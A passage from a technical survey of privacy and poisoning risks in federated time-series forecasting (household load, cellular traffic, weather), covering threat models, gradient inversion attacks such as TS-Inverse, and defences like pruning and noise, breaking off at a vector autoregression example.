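# Security of time-series forecasting models trained across many data holders

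## Forecasting from data held by many parties, and who can attack it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several owners keep to themselves. Each owner trains a copy of the model on its own records and shares only the resulting changes to the model. A coordinator merges the changes and sends the improved model back, and the cycle repeats. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method and introduced its standard algorithms in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had in mind data on phones, such as photographs and typed messages. Other researchers have since applied the method to time series, which are measurements ordered in time, and to forecasting in particular.

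Household electricity load, mobile base station traffic and regional temperature are typical forecasting targets. The clients, such as smart meters, base stations or weather institutes, hold the data and train the model locally. The server collects what they send and combines it into the global model. A client's update is what it sends in one round, either a gradient or the changed model parameters, usually called weights. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how the forecast error responds to a small change in each parameter.

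The reasons for leaving the data in place vary. European data protection law covers household energy data, and Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *TS-Inverse*, treat that law as the obstacle to central collection. Load readings can show when people are at home and which appliances they run, as Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*. For base stations, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention-Based Federated Learning for Wireless Traffic Prediction*, worry at least as much about the network capacity needed to send raw measurements to a data centre as about privacy. In meteorology, countries and regions run different sensors and hesitate to expose their data, according to Chen, Long and colleagues (2023) in *Prompt Federated Learning for Weather Forecasting*.

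A leak does not hurt everyone equally. In *A critical overview of privacy-preserving approaches for collaborative forecasting*, Gonçalves, Bessa and Pinson (2020) write that a competitor gains little from learning that a renewable plant produced 30 MWh in a particular hour, and they call a leak a confidentiality breach only if another party reconstructs the entire dataset. A household would probably consider a much smaller leak a breach.

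### From one series to training examples

A forecasting model receives the last H values of a series, the observations, and returns forecasts for the next F values, the targets. Training adjusts the parameters w so as to reduce the mean squared error

$$L(w) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{t=1}^{F}\left(\hat{s}_t - s_t\right)^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the true value t steps ahead and $\hat{s}_t$ the model's forecast of it. Some researchers use the absolute error instead. The choice has a bearing on security, because the gradient of a squared error grows with the size of the miss. The gradient therefore carries information about how large the target was, and a wildly false target pulls harder on the model than a mildly false one.

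A household has only one load series, but a model needs many examples, so a rolling window is used to divide the series into overlapping examples. A year of hourly readings has 8,760 values. With H = 24 and F = 24, the first window contains hours 1 to 24 as observations and hours 25 to 48 as targets, and each later window starts one hour after the previous one. This gives 8,760 − 48 + 1 = 8,713 windows. For cellular traffic, Zhang and colleagues instead forecast a single step ahead, using the most recent values and values from the same point in earlier periods, because traffic repeats itself.

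The windows overlap heavily, so those 8,713 examples contain 418,224 numbers but only 8,760 distinct readings. Except near the two ends of the year, each reading occurs in 48 windows, 24 times as a target and 24 times as an observation. An attacker who recovers one window therefore also has parts of dozens of others. Labeled photographs do not overlap in this way. Gonçalves and colleagues describe the same problem in linear forecasting models, where targets and inputs share most of their values, and conclude that privacy methods from ordinary regression need to be re-examined before anyone applies them to time series.

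### One round of training

McMahan and colleagues describe two algorithms. In both, the server starts round $t$ by sending the current global parameters $w_t$ to all clients or a random fraction $C$ of them.

In the simpler algorithm, FedSGD (federated stochastic gradient descent), client k computes one gradient $g_k$ of its average error at $w_t$ and sends it. The server takes one step against the weighted mean of the gradients:

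$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k .$$

Here K is the number of clients, $n_k$ the number of windows client k holds, n the total over all clients, and η the learning rate, which sets the step size. In the original form, each client computes its gradient over all of its data. In the smart-meter setting of Meijer and colleagues, it uses a single batch of a few windows, so each update is tied much more closely to particular days in particular homes.

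The same result comes out if every client takes the step itself, $w_{t+1}^k = w_t - \eta g_k$, and the server averages the resulting parameters. Once the algorithm has this form, nothing obliges the client to stop after one step. FedAvg (federated averaging) lets it continue: the client divides its windows into batches of size B, takes one gradient step per batch, passes over its data E times, and only then sends its weights. The server computes

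$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

A client takes about $E n_k / B$ steps per round. For the household above, with batches of 64 windows and one pass, that is 137 steps. Taking many steps per round was meant to save communication, and the Google researchers needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with FedSGD. As a side effect, the server receives the sum of many steps, each computed from a slightly different model, instead of one gradient computed from a known model.

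McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works by training two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a much lower error on the full training data than either model alone. The server therefore starts each round by sending the same $w_t$ to every participating client, so a client receives a fresh copy of the global model each time it takes part.

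Forecasting papers often drop the weights $n_k/n$ and take the plain mean. Meijer and colleagues do this, as do Sievers and colleagues in their basic set-up. A meter with one month of readings then counts as much as one with three years. The original rule treats data volume more fairly, but it relies on each client to report its own sample count, and the server has no records to check it against.

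### Two ways of dividing the data, and training without a server

All the data can be pictured as one table, with a row for each example and a column for each variable. Gonçalves and colleagues distinguish two ways in which owners can divide it. In data split by records, each owner has all the columns for its own rows. The standard case is a thousand households, each with its own load windows in the same format. Both algorithms above assume this kind of split, because the server can average parameters only if every client trains the same model on the same kind of input.

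In data split by variables, the owners hold different columns for the same rows. Two neighbouring wind farms X and Y are an example. Wind that reaches Y now may reach X in an hour, so a joint model of their output would read, in its smallest version,

$$x_t = a\,x_{t-1} + b\,y_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad y_t = c\,x_{t-1} + d\,y_{t-1} + u_t ,$$

where a to d are the coefficients to estimate and $e_t$ and $u_t$ are errors. This is a vector autoregression, a model that predicts each variable from the past of all of them. The owner of X cannot estimate b from its own data. It also needs something from Y every time it makes a forecast, long after training has ended. Regional temperature can fall on either side of the distinction: stations that each train the same single-station model have a split by records, while a model that predicts one station from its neighbours has a split by variables.

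The owners could also give all their data to a trusted central party that fits the model for them. Gonçalves and colleagues consider this the simplest solution but report that many owners refuse it. Manzoor (2025), in *Securing Intelligent Networks*, a doctoral thesis on federated load forecasting, uses no server and has the clients pass models among themselves along a line, a ring or a shared bus. No single party sees everything, and no single failure stops the training. But because each client receives models directly from its peers, neighbouring clients, rather than a server, have the opportunity to pry.

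### Why honest clients differ

McMahan and colleagues did not assume that clients hold similar data. If the data were spread over the clients at random, each client's average error would equal, in expectation, the average error over all the data. In the cases they focused on, a client's average error can be an arbitrarily bad approximation of the overall average. Such data is usually called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) or, more plainly, heterogeneous.

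Households differ in when their electricity load peaks and how much they use, and each client is typically one private home, so the data are never averaged over several people before training. Meters also differ in how much usable data they contribute. Rahman, Moriano and Khan (2025), in *Electrical Load Forecasting over Multihop Smart Metering Networks with Federated Learning*, name this imbalance as the main reason existing methods forecast poorly. Cellular traffic depends on what a district is used for, and it shifts as people carry their phones between districts. Chen and Long (2026), in *Federated Weather Modeling on Sensor Data*, describe how temperature depends on geography and terrain. A coastal station and one in a mountain valley can both be right while their models conflict.

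It is less clear how much this reduces accuracy than the number of proposed remedies suggests. Zhang and colleagues group similar base stations and weight their models, and report errors up to 10 percent lower than existing methods on one real dataset and up to 30 percent lower on another. *Federated Learning for 5G Base Station Traffic Forecasting* (Efraimidis, 2022) used measurements from three base stations in Spain and found federated training as accurate as central training, with no gain from the more advanced ways of combining updates. However, a sample of three stations is weak evidence about a network of thousands.

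Researchers also disagree about whether the data within a single client is uniform. Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Prompt Learning for Weather Foundation Models on Devices*, list the sameness of the data within each weather device as one of the difficulties. A partly overlapping team, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026), argues in *Bi-level Heterogeneous Learning for Time Series Foundation Models* that one client's series can contain several regimes and drift over time, and that methods from image and text work fail when they assume otherwise. The later view seems right for household load, because a new heat pump or a new tenant can change the curve overnight.

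Differences between clients matter for security because robust aggregation, in which the server limits the influence of outlying updates, has to work with clients that are outliers for innocent reasons. They also matter for privacy, since some remedies for heterogeneity require clients to send more than an update. In the scheme of Zhang and colleagues, each base station computes an average week of its traffic, which has a correlation of 0.95 with the original series, and sends a small share of the result to the server. That may be harmless for a base station, but a home's average week is roughly the occupancy pattern that federated training should have kept private.

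In the newer *FeDaL* method (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2025), each client builds a small set of artificial series and adjusts them until they produce nearly the same gradients as a batch of its real data. The client then adds noise to their frequency components, aligns them with the real batch again, and uploads them. Gradient inversion, the attack that reconstructs training data from an update, also searches for series whose gradients match those of the real data. The noise should help, but Gonçalves and colleagues had already criticized an older masking technique of this type on the grounds that noise on frequency components satisfies no formal definition of privacy.

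### Four positions for an attacker

The Google paper claimed that federated learning is more secure because there is no central store of records, so an attacker has to go to the device. It also argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it. Both points are correct, and the first gives real protection against a thief who copies databases. But McMahan and colleagues conceded that clients still have to place some trust in the server, and they left clients that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work. Much of the later literature on attacks starts from those two gaps.

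| Position | What it sees | What it can change | What it may want | In central training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious server | Each client's update in each round; the global model; the training settings | Nothing: it follows the protocol | Private data, such as a household's load curve | No need for an attack: the operator already has the records |
| Malicious client | Its own data; the global model in each round it joins | Its training data; its update | Wrong forecasts, for everyone or at chosen hours; delay and extra cost; other clients' data | In part: a supplier can falsify records but sends no updates |
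| Outsider with the finished model | Forecasts, or the weights if the owner publishes them | Nothing in training | To learn whose data went into training; to prepare false inputs | Yes |
| Whoever controls a sensor | The sensor's readings; the model too, if its weights are public | Readings, during training or at the moment of forecasting | Wrong forecasts: a false alarm, or silence before a real event | Yes |

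Researchers usually assume that the server is honest but curious, meaning that it does its job correctly but also tries to learn private data. Meijer and colleagues assume that it knows the model's architecture, the loss function, the learning rate, the batch size and the lengths H and F, and that it holds an auxiliary dataset resembling the clients' data. The server knows most of this because it sets the training strategy. The auxiliary dataset is an extra assumption, but a plausible one for electricity load, where researchers work with public datasets.

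Standard aggregation accepts updates without checking them, so whatever a malicious client sends ends up, diluted, in everyone's model. The client can corrupt its training data (data poisoning) or alter the update directly (model poisoning). The damage may be general, or it may be limited to a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern. Sievers and colleagues describe the consequences in a power system, where batteries charge at the wrong hours, demand response misfires, and the grid operator's expected net load is also wrong when many buildings err in the same direction. Researchers use the term "Byzantine client" to cover both malice and malfunction, since a broken meter can do some of the same harm.

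An attacker's least obvious aim is to delay training. Manzoor presents an attack that leaves the global model's accuracy intact but increases the number of training rounds, so every participant uses more energy and bandwidth. A defence that monitors only forecast error would not detect it.

Clients can also try to learn about each other's data. If two institutes train together and the server takes the plain mean of their weights, either one can double the new global model and subtract its own weights to get the other's exactly. With a thousand households, the same method gives each household only the sum of the other 999 households' weights. Weather institutes and utilities are likely to train in small consortia, so they have less of this protection than large groups of household meters.

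An outsider typically tries to learn whether a given household's data were in the training set, which is called membership inference. This attack works from the finished model, so it also applies to central training. The outsider's capabilities depend heavily on whether they have the weights or can only request forecasts. In weather forecasting, the weights of the best learned models are generally public, and *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) therefore assumes an attacker with full knowledge of the model.

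Their own target was GenCast, a global weather model that Google trained centrally, and their attacker controls a sensor. By changing less than 0.1 percent of the measurements, a smaller share than one polar-orbiting satellite contributes, they made the model forecast hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain that did not occur. They also moved the predicted path of Hurricane Katrina away from New Orleans. They required the changes to average out to zero and stay within the normal noise of each variable, and even under theoretically ideal conditions a detector caught fewer than 3.1 percent of them. The researchers altered the gridded atmospheric state that the model takes as input. They assumed that an attacker could make the same changes through a sensor, but a real satellite operator could reach that grid only through data assimilation, which blends its readings with those of many other sources.

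Imgrund and colleagues count 49 American, 14 European and 3 Chinese satellites among the system's data sources. According to *Forecasting Fails* (2025), the growing reliance on independent data providers gives attackers weaker points of entry, and an intrusion has already compromised four websites of the American weather agency NOAA and briefly interrupted its satellite imagery. That intrusion is only a partial precedent, because it disrupted a service but did not falsify a forecast.

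Attackers could thus control sensors before federated training existed, but federated training makes one countermeasure harder. A central operator can compare a suspicious thermometer's readings with those from nearby stations before training starts. In a federated system, only the client has access to the readings, and the server receives only a model update based partly on them. An update from an honest weather institute with one compromised instrument therefore looks much like one from a malicious client.

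### What is in operation

Sievers and colleagues state that energy forecasting increasingly uses federated learning, but the uses they list are research papers. A limited search of the electricity sector found no utility or grid operator that documents using federated forecasting in routine service. The search did not cover mobile operators, equipment vendors or weather services. The paper that comes closest to a physical installation is *Real-Time Federated Learning for Smart Energy Management in an Educational Building*, whose title suggests a single building. *Optimizing Federated Learning for Scalable Power-demand Forecasting in Microgrids* (2025) proposes a design that trains models on smart meters and aggregates them in the cloud. In meteorology, the overview by Chen and Long describes only research projects.

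The evidence on attacks and defences therefore comes almost entirely from simulations, in which one program runs the server and all the clients on recorded data. Some of the recordings are old or short. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) uses hourly traffic from Milan and Trento between 1 November 2013 and 1 January 2014, and 16 days from a private operator, from 28 December 2020 to 12 January 2021. The Milan and Trento data predate 5G. The private operator's data have 384 hourly values per series, largely from the New Year holidays in a pandemic winter.

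Since 2025 researchers have also begun to train time-series foundation models in this way. A foundation model learns from many kinds of series and can then forecast a series it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot forecasting. Two of the designs come from the Sydney group behind much of the weather work, and both train a model from scratch on public datasets split among simulated clients. In FeDaL, Chen and colleagues reduce the error in reconstructing masked stretches of a series by 4 percent on one collection and 9 percent on another, compared with the best earlier federated method. They also illustrate how much clients' data can differ, since a window of 120 steps covers five days of hourly weather data but two hours of minute-by-minute energy data. The 2026 successor, FedTRL, has a lower squared error than a model trained on the pooled data on seven of eight standard benchmarks.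 The margins are small, for example 0.181 against 0.189 on electricity, and the pooled model does better on the eighth. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that keeping data separate must reduce accuracy.

The third design, *FedChronos* (Sharma, Auluck and Azim, 2026), freezes a small version of the foundation model Chronos, with 8.4 million parameters, and trains an add-on of 98,304 parameters. The experiment simulates, on a single graphics processor, 15 Indian agricultural markets training the add-on on their daily commodity prices. Sending only the add-on shrinks each update from 33 megabytes to 384 kilobytes, which a rural connection can carry. The best configuration has a mean absolute percentage error of about 70 percent, against roughly 102 percent for the unadapted model. That error is still larger than the price difference in the paper's opening example, where a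 potato farmer must choose between 800 rupees per quintal at home and a possible 1,100 in Delhi, a difference of less than 40 percent.

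## Reconstructing a client's series from its update

A server knows the model it sent out and the gradient that came back. It can therefore invent a window, compute the gradient that this window would have produced, and check how far the result is from the real one. Gradient inversion turns that check into a search. The server starts from random numbers (dummy data) and adjusts them until their gradient matches the client's:

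$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla_w L(x, y),\; g\big).$$

Here g is the gradient the client sent, x is the observations, y is the targets, and d measures the distance between two gradients. The search works like training in reverse, since the model stays fixed and the data change. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method in 2019 in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. The client cannot detect the search because the server runs it on its own computers after the round ends.

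*Attacking Federated Time Series Forecasting Models* (Meijer, 2024), a master's thesis written at Delft and the Dutch research organisation TNO, applied the attack to household load. The thesis was motivated by grid operators, who want to predict which neighbourhood transformers will be overloaded. The earlier studies of private load forecasting that Meijer cites had compared privacy settings with forecast accuracy, but none had run an attack.

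### Exact recovery from one window

If the update comes from a single window, part of the problem needs no search at all. Suppose the model ends in a linear layer, as many forecasting models do. The layer receives a list of numbers x and returns the forecasts $\hat{y} = Wx + b$. With F targets and the mean squared error, the gradient for the i-th bias is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} = \frac{2}{F}\,(\hat{y}_i - y_i) = \delta_i ,$$

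and the gradient for the weight that connects input j to forecast i is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ij}} = \delta_i\, x_j .$$

Row $i$ of the weight gradient is thus the input $x$ multiplied by $\delta_i$, which is also entry $i$ of the bias gradient. The server divides the row by this entry to recover $x$, then computes the forecast $\hat{y}$ and gets the targets from $y_i = \hat{y}_i - \tfrac{F}{2}\delta_i$.

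Take a layer with two inputs and two forecasts:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.4 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad x = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix}, \quad y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 \\ 0.7 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The forecast is (0.6, 0.4), so the errors are (0.1, −0.3). With two targets, the factor 2/F equals 1, so the bias gradient is also (0.1, −0.3). The weight gradient has the rows (0.05, 0.02) and (−0.15, −0.06). The server has W and b and receives these gradients. It divides the first row by 0.1 to get (0.5, 0.2), which is x. Dividing the second row by −0.3 gives the same result. Subtracting the errors from the forecast gives (0.6 − 0.1, 0.4 + 0.3) = (0.5, 0.7), which is y.

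The recovered x is the household's raw history only if the whole model is linear. In a deeper network, x holds the values of the last hidden layer, which the earlier layers computed from the history. The attacker recovers the targets exactly in both cases, because the calculation doesn't use the earlier layers. Meijer and colleagues derive this target recovery for a batch of one and use it in their attack. If a network's first layer is fully connected, the attacker can also recover the history, because the same division works there on the raw input.

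### How forecasting differs from image classification

In image classification, each example's target is a label from a short list. For a single image, an attacker can usually infer the label from the gradient and then search only for the image. In forecasting, each window's target is F real numbers, which are as private as the observations. With 24 hourly observations and 24 hourly targets, the server must recover 48 numbers, and the 24 targets have no counterpart in an attack on a classifier.

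The distance measure matters too. *Inverting Gradients* (Geiping et al., 2020), which became a standard attack on images, compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. Ignoring length does little damage in a classifier. In the example above, however, doubling both errors to (0.2, −0.6) doubles every entry of the gradient and leaves its direction unchanged, so an attack that uses only direction cannot distinguish the true targets (0.5, 0.7) from (0.4, 1.0).

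Attacks on images also add a smoothness term, which penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, because most neighbouring pixels in a photograph have similar colours. A household's electricity load, however, jumps when someone switches on an oven, and a smoothness term flattens these jumps. Meijer and colleagues found that the smoothness term made reconstructions of time series worse.

### Averaging over a batch

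The division fails once the client averages over several windows. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No More Guessing*, write out what the server gets in that case. For a batch of B windows, row i of the weight gradient divided by the i-th bias gradient is

$$o_i = \sum_{k=1}^{B} \alpha_k\, x^{(k)}, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{\delta_i^{(k)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{B} \delta_i^{(m)}} ,$$

a mixture of all the inputs, weighted by errors that the server does not know.

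If the example has a second window, with x′ = (0.3, 0.6) and y′ = (0.7, 0.62), that window's errors are (−0.3, 0.1). The first bias gradient is then the average of 0.1 and −0.3, or −0.1, and the first row of the weight gradient is (−0.02, −0.08). Dividing that row by the bias gradient gives (0.2, 0.8). This equals −0.5 times the first window plus 1.5 times the second, so it matches neither window and does not lie between them. The same division for the second row gives (0.6, 0). The server can infer from the disagreement between the two results that the update covers more than one window, but many pairs of windows would fit the same update.

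However, averaging does not protect all windows equally. The weights α are proportional to the errors, so a window that the model forecasts badly dominates the mixture. If the forecast for one window in a batch of four is off by 3 units and the others are off by 0.1 each, all in the same direction, the first window makes up 91 percent of the mixture. A household's most unusual day is therefore the least protected. This agrees with *Privacy Leakage in Federated Home Applications Using Gradient Inversion Algorithms* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which found in simulated attacks on household metering data that small batches, few training iterations and extreme values leak most.

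Work on images offers a plausible explanation for the effect of training time. According to *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), a well-trained model produces more similar gradients for different data than an untrained one, which gives the search less information. Training does not make the exact division for a single window any harder, unless the forecast is perfect.

### TS-Inverse

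Meijer and colleagues designed the *TS-Inverse* attack for forecasting models. An honest-but-curious server that already holds the training settings and an auxiliary dataset needs one FedSGD gradient from one client to run it.

Before the search begins, the server runs windows of the auxiliary data through the global model and records the gradient that each one produces. It then trains a second network, the inversion network, to predict the window from the gradient. For each reading, this network predicts quantiles rather than a single value. A quantile is a value below which the true reading should fall with a stated probability, so the quantiles give the server a lower and an upper bound. Since gradients depend on the current parameters, the server would in principle have to retrain the inversion network for a later version of the global model.

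The search itself then minimises a sum of four terms:

$$\lVert \nabla_w L(x,y) - g \rVert_1 + \lambda_Q R_Q + \lambda_P R_P + \lambda_T R_T .$$

The first term is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two gradients. Unlike a comparison of directions, it accounts for the gradients' lengths, and a few large entries dominate it less than they would a sum of squares. $R_Q$ penalises values outside the learned bounds. $R_P$ rewards series that repeat after a fixed period, such as a day, and $R_T$ rewards series that follow a trend. The λ's set how much each term counts. These terms replace the smoothness assumption with assumptions that suit electricity load better, though the periodicity term presumably makes the reconstruction of an unusual day look more ordinary.

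Meijer and colleagues measure success by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE). This is the absolute error divided by the average of the true and reconstructed values, averaged over all readings. It ranges from 0 for an exact reconstruction to 2. A reconstruction that is 10 percent too high throughout scores 0.095. A flat line at 0.5 scores about 0.58 if the true readings are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real load is not spread evenly, but an attack that scores near 0.58 has probably recovered little about how load varies over the day.

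The experiments cover four datasets and several types of network. On the Electricity dataset, the search without the extra terms reconstructed the observations fed to a temporal convolutional network (TCN) with an error of 0.081 when the batch held one window, about the error of a curve 8 percent too high. With four windows, the error was 0.554. Because a TCN slides small filters along the series, the simple division does not return the history, but the search still came close when the batch held one window.

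The extra terms are meant for larger batches, and Meijer and colleagues tested them on batches of four. In the version of the paper that forms the core of Meijer's thesis, they claim a reconstruction error two to ten times lower overall than that of earlier attacks, but only for non-recurrent architectures.

A client's series is harder to reconstruct from the update of a recurrent model. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) reads the series one value at a time and uses the same weights at every step. Its gradient is therefore a sum over time steps, even for one window, and dividing a weight gradient by a bias gradient gives only a weighted mixture of the window's readings. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a TCN also reuses its weights along the series. The GRU's gates, which distort the signal anew at each step, probably make the search harder as well. Meijer and colleagues show what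 leaks from GRU models in plots, without error figures, so the results can't be compared directly with the 0.081 for the TCN.

The targets are less safe than the observations. If a GRU passes its final state to a linear layer that returns all F forecasts at once, the division works at that layer regardless of the GRU's earlier computations. At batch size one, the server then gets the exact targets. With a forecast horizon of 24 hours, one such update for each day would give the server the complete load series without reconstructing any observations. The division fails only if the GRU produces its forecasts one after another through a shared output layer, because that layer's gradient is again a sum over steps.

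### Pruning and noise

Clients can defend against reconstruction by altering their gradients before sending them, for example by pruning, which sets the smallest entries to zero. Meijer and colleagues tested such defences on a fully connected network (FCN) and the Electricity data, and pruning barely reduced the leak. The derivation suggests that this is because one row of the weight gradient and one bias entry are enough to recover an input. The gradient therefore repeats the same information many times, and pruning removes the entries that carry the least of it.

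Adding Gaussian noise to the gradient was much more effective against TS-Inverse, raising its observation error to 0.593, roughly the level of the flat line above. But another attack, trained on noisy gradients, reached an error of 0.222 under the same defence. A reconstruction that is 25 percent too high throughout would have the same error, and at that accuracy an observer could probably still see when a home is empty.

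The idea of learning to undo a defence comes from *Learning to Invert*, an earlier image attack that trains a network to map gradients to data. If the server knows what kind of noise the clients add, it can add the same kind to the gradients of its auxiliary windows and train the network to recover the data despite the noise. Repetition in the gradient also helps, because in a linear layer with 24 outputs every row is a separate noisy copy of the same input. Testing the noise only against TS-Inverse would have made it look effective. The results cover one network and one dataset, and the noise had no formal differential privacy guarantee.

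*Privacy Auditing of Lithium-Ion Battery Ageing Model by Recovering Time-Series Data* (2025) used differentially private training. The model is a transformer, a network that weighs all parts of a sequence against one another. It estimates the capacity an electric-car battery discharges from its current and voltage, which is time-series regression but not forecasting in the strict sense. The data come from ten commercial cells that a laboratory aged over 23 months with a standard urban driving cycle. The attacker sees one client's update before the server averages it with others.

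The study used two recovery methods. One makes random changes to a guessed signal and keeps those that bring the gradients closer together. Its error levelled off at 5 × 10⁻⁷ without noise and 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ with noise. The other tries signals from a battery held out of training, and its error levelled off at 10⁻¹⁰ without noise and 10⁻⁹ with noise.

The plotted signal does not show the near-perfect recovery that these numbers suggest. The reconstruction follows the original up to about time step 60, where the signal drops suddenly, and then drifts away from it. The algorithm is guided by the mismatch between gradients, so the tiny errors may well be errors in the gradients, not in the signal. The second method also had an easy task, because the spare battery had gone through the same driving cycle as the others, while real drivers do not share a driving cycle. The study does show that noise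 leaves the attacker with a residual error, but in the worst case noise also raised the model's own training loss from 0.01 to 0.05.

### A server that chooses the weights

The attacks described so far do not alter the training protocol. Diana and colleagues instead let the server choose the parameters it sends to the client. The server cannot add layers or otherwise change the architecture. It must know the range of each input feature but needs no auxiliary data. The researchers assume the client loads whatever parameters it receives, computes one gradient over its full dataset, and sends that gradient back.

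The attack separates records that were averaged together in the gradient. It works on a first layer of ReLU neurons, which pass a signal on only if it exceeds a threshold, so a record contributes to a neuron's gradient only if it passes that neuron's threshold. The server gives all neurons in the layer the same weights but different thresholds. After a correction for scale, the difference between the gradients of two neighbouring neurons contains only the records that fall between their thresholds. If there is exactly one such record, the server can recover it with the division used in the one-window case.

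It is hard to tell whether a slice holds one record or a mixture of several, because either way it is a row of numbers. With photographs, an attacker can check the result by eye. Diana and colleagues point out that this hardly helps with tables of numbers, and their own earlier attack provided no way to distinguish its successes from its failures. Load curves fall somewhere in between. A reconstructed curve with a quiet night and an evening peak looks convincing, but so would the average of two different days.

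The new attack, called verifiable gradient inversion, tests each slice in the following round. The server cuts the slice more finely and draws new weights for the last layer, which changes the model's error on every record. If each of the finer slices holds at most one record, the old mixture can be written as a combination of the new slices. If two records still share a slice, they now appear in different proportions, and the old mixture can't be written this way. The test gives the right answer with probability 1 under mild conditions, such as linearly independent records within the slice.

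Diana and colleagues tested this attack on a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. In one task, which was to predict Californians' incomes from census records, the attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's records within 11 rounds and had certified them all by round 12. The earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even with information about how far apart the records were. After four rounds, the earlier attack had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, with no way to separate them. The new attack also recovered the whole dataset in a house-price task. It recovers each record's continuous target as well as its inputs, and the researchers believe it is the first attack proven to do so in regression.

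No experiment tested the attack on forecasting. The remaining tests used photographs and a classification task with 561 features computed from smartphone motion signals, where rounding errors prevented complete recovery. We can therefore only infer whether the attack would work on load forecasting. The mathematics applies to any model that feeds the window into a fully connected ReLU layer, but not, without changes, to a TCN, a GRU or a transformer. Overlapping windows could hinder the attack, since neighbouring windows in a quiet series are nearly identical and hard to put into separate slices. In an empty home with constant load, they may be exactly identical.

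The overlap between windows also helps the attacker. The step that recovers the target solves for a single number, whereas a day-ahead forecast has 24 targets, but each of those values is also an observation in later windows. A client's 2,048 consecutive hourly windows of 24 observations contain 2,071 distinct readings, about 86 days' worth, and an attacker who recovered the observations would have all of these without recovering any targets.

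A client could probably catch this server by checking the model, because a first layer in which all neurons have the same weights is easy to detect, and a model with such parameters would forecast badly. Diana and colleagues assume that clients make no such checks.

### Larger batches and many local steps

A batch of one is unlikely in routine training, because a household with a year of hourly data would need 8,713 rounds to go through its windows once. It could arise in a meter that keeps learning after installation and sends an update for each new day. There is little published evidence on forecasting with larger batches and an honest-but-curious server. Meijer and colleagues report TCN errors for batches of one, two and four windows, and at four the plain search is already close to guessing. Batches of 64, as in ordinary training, are far larger than any of these.

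FedAvg also makes reconstruction harder because the server receives only the sum of a client's steps. If the learning rate is small and the model barely moves, the sum of the household's 137 steps is close to the gradient over the whole year, so the server has to reconstruct the series from roughly the equivalent of a batch of 8,713. This approximation gets worse as the model moves further.

A server that chooses the weights loses less. Diana and colleagues repeated the income experiment with a client that holds 1,024 records and trains locally with FedAvg. The table shows how many records the attack recovered correctly after 30 rounds, then how many false ones it produced, both averaged over several runs.

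| Passes over the data per round | Batches of 128 | Batches of 256 | Batches of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 560.0 / 17.5 | 802.5 / 47.0 | 803.7 / 182.0 |
| 2 | 418.5 / 19.5 | 646.5 / 57.0 | 863.3 / 116.0 |
| 3 | 324.0 / 28.5 | 520.5 / 67.5 | 761.3 / 136.0 |
| 5 | 258.5 / 26.5 | 403.0 / 67.5 | 547.0 / 137.7 |

Smaller batches protect the client better because they require more steps. This reverses the rule for a single gradient, where small batches leak most. With five passes in batches of 128, the client takes 40 steps, and the attack still recovers a quarter of its records. The certificate is no longer perfect, because the model's drift can be mistaken for a record. A learning rate of 0.0001 probably helped the attacker by keeping that drift small. The experiment does not cover 137 steps at a higher rate, which would be harder for the attacker.

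Local training thus makes reconstruction harder, but it is a weak guarantee of privacy because the server normally sets the batch size, the number of passes and the learning rate. A server operator who wants to read the data can request small batches and a single step. Clients that rely on averaging for their privacy would need to enforce a minimum batch size and number of steps themselves, or use secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server.

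The best argument against alarm comes from computer vision. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) attacked modern image classifiers and object detectors under an honest-but-curious server. They consider reconstruction improbable in up-to-date configurations, even from a single image, and they found that resistance grew as the models came closer to what companies deploy. They leave open whether this holds for other kinds of data. There are reasons to doubt that it does for load forecasting, since a window of 48 numbers is a far smaller target than a photograph, and a small fully connected network has few of the components that they believe cause the resistance. Their work also shows that a failed attack does not prove a model is secure. On one detector, attacks failed in single-precision arithmetic only because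 the quantity they were minimising varied by about 10⁻¹⁰.

In a Swedish pilot project that Valadi and colleagues describe, two healthcare providers trained a model together to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that gradient inversion could expose, and the providers did not extend the project. Their data were tabular. Diana and colleagues later demonstrated exact recovery of tabular data, but only for a server that tampers with the model.

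## Leakage when each party holds a different variable

Gradient inversion uses an update that one client computed on complete examples. Competing wind farms training a joint model can't compute such an update, because each farm holds only its own part of every example. They have to exchange intermediate results for the same hours, and a curious competitor can use these to try to infer another farm's data.

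The farms have good reason to cooperate. Gonçalves and colleagues used hourly data from 44 small solar installations in Évora, Portugal, recorded between February 2011 and March 2013. Sharing data reduced the mean absolute error of one-hour-ahead forecasts by at least 10 percent for 33 of the 44, compared with a model that used only each owner's past data.

### What two wind farms must compute together

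The joint model is a vector autoregression (VAR), as in the earlier example of farms X and Y. With n owners and p lags, its general form is

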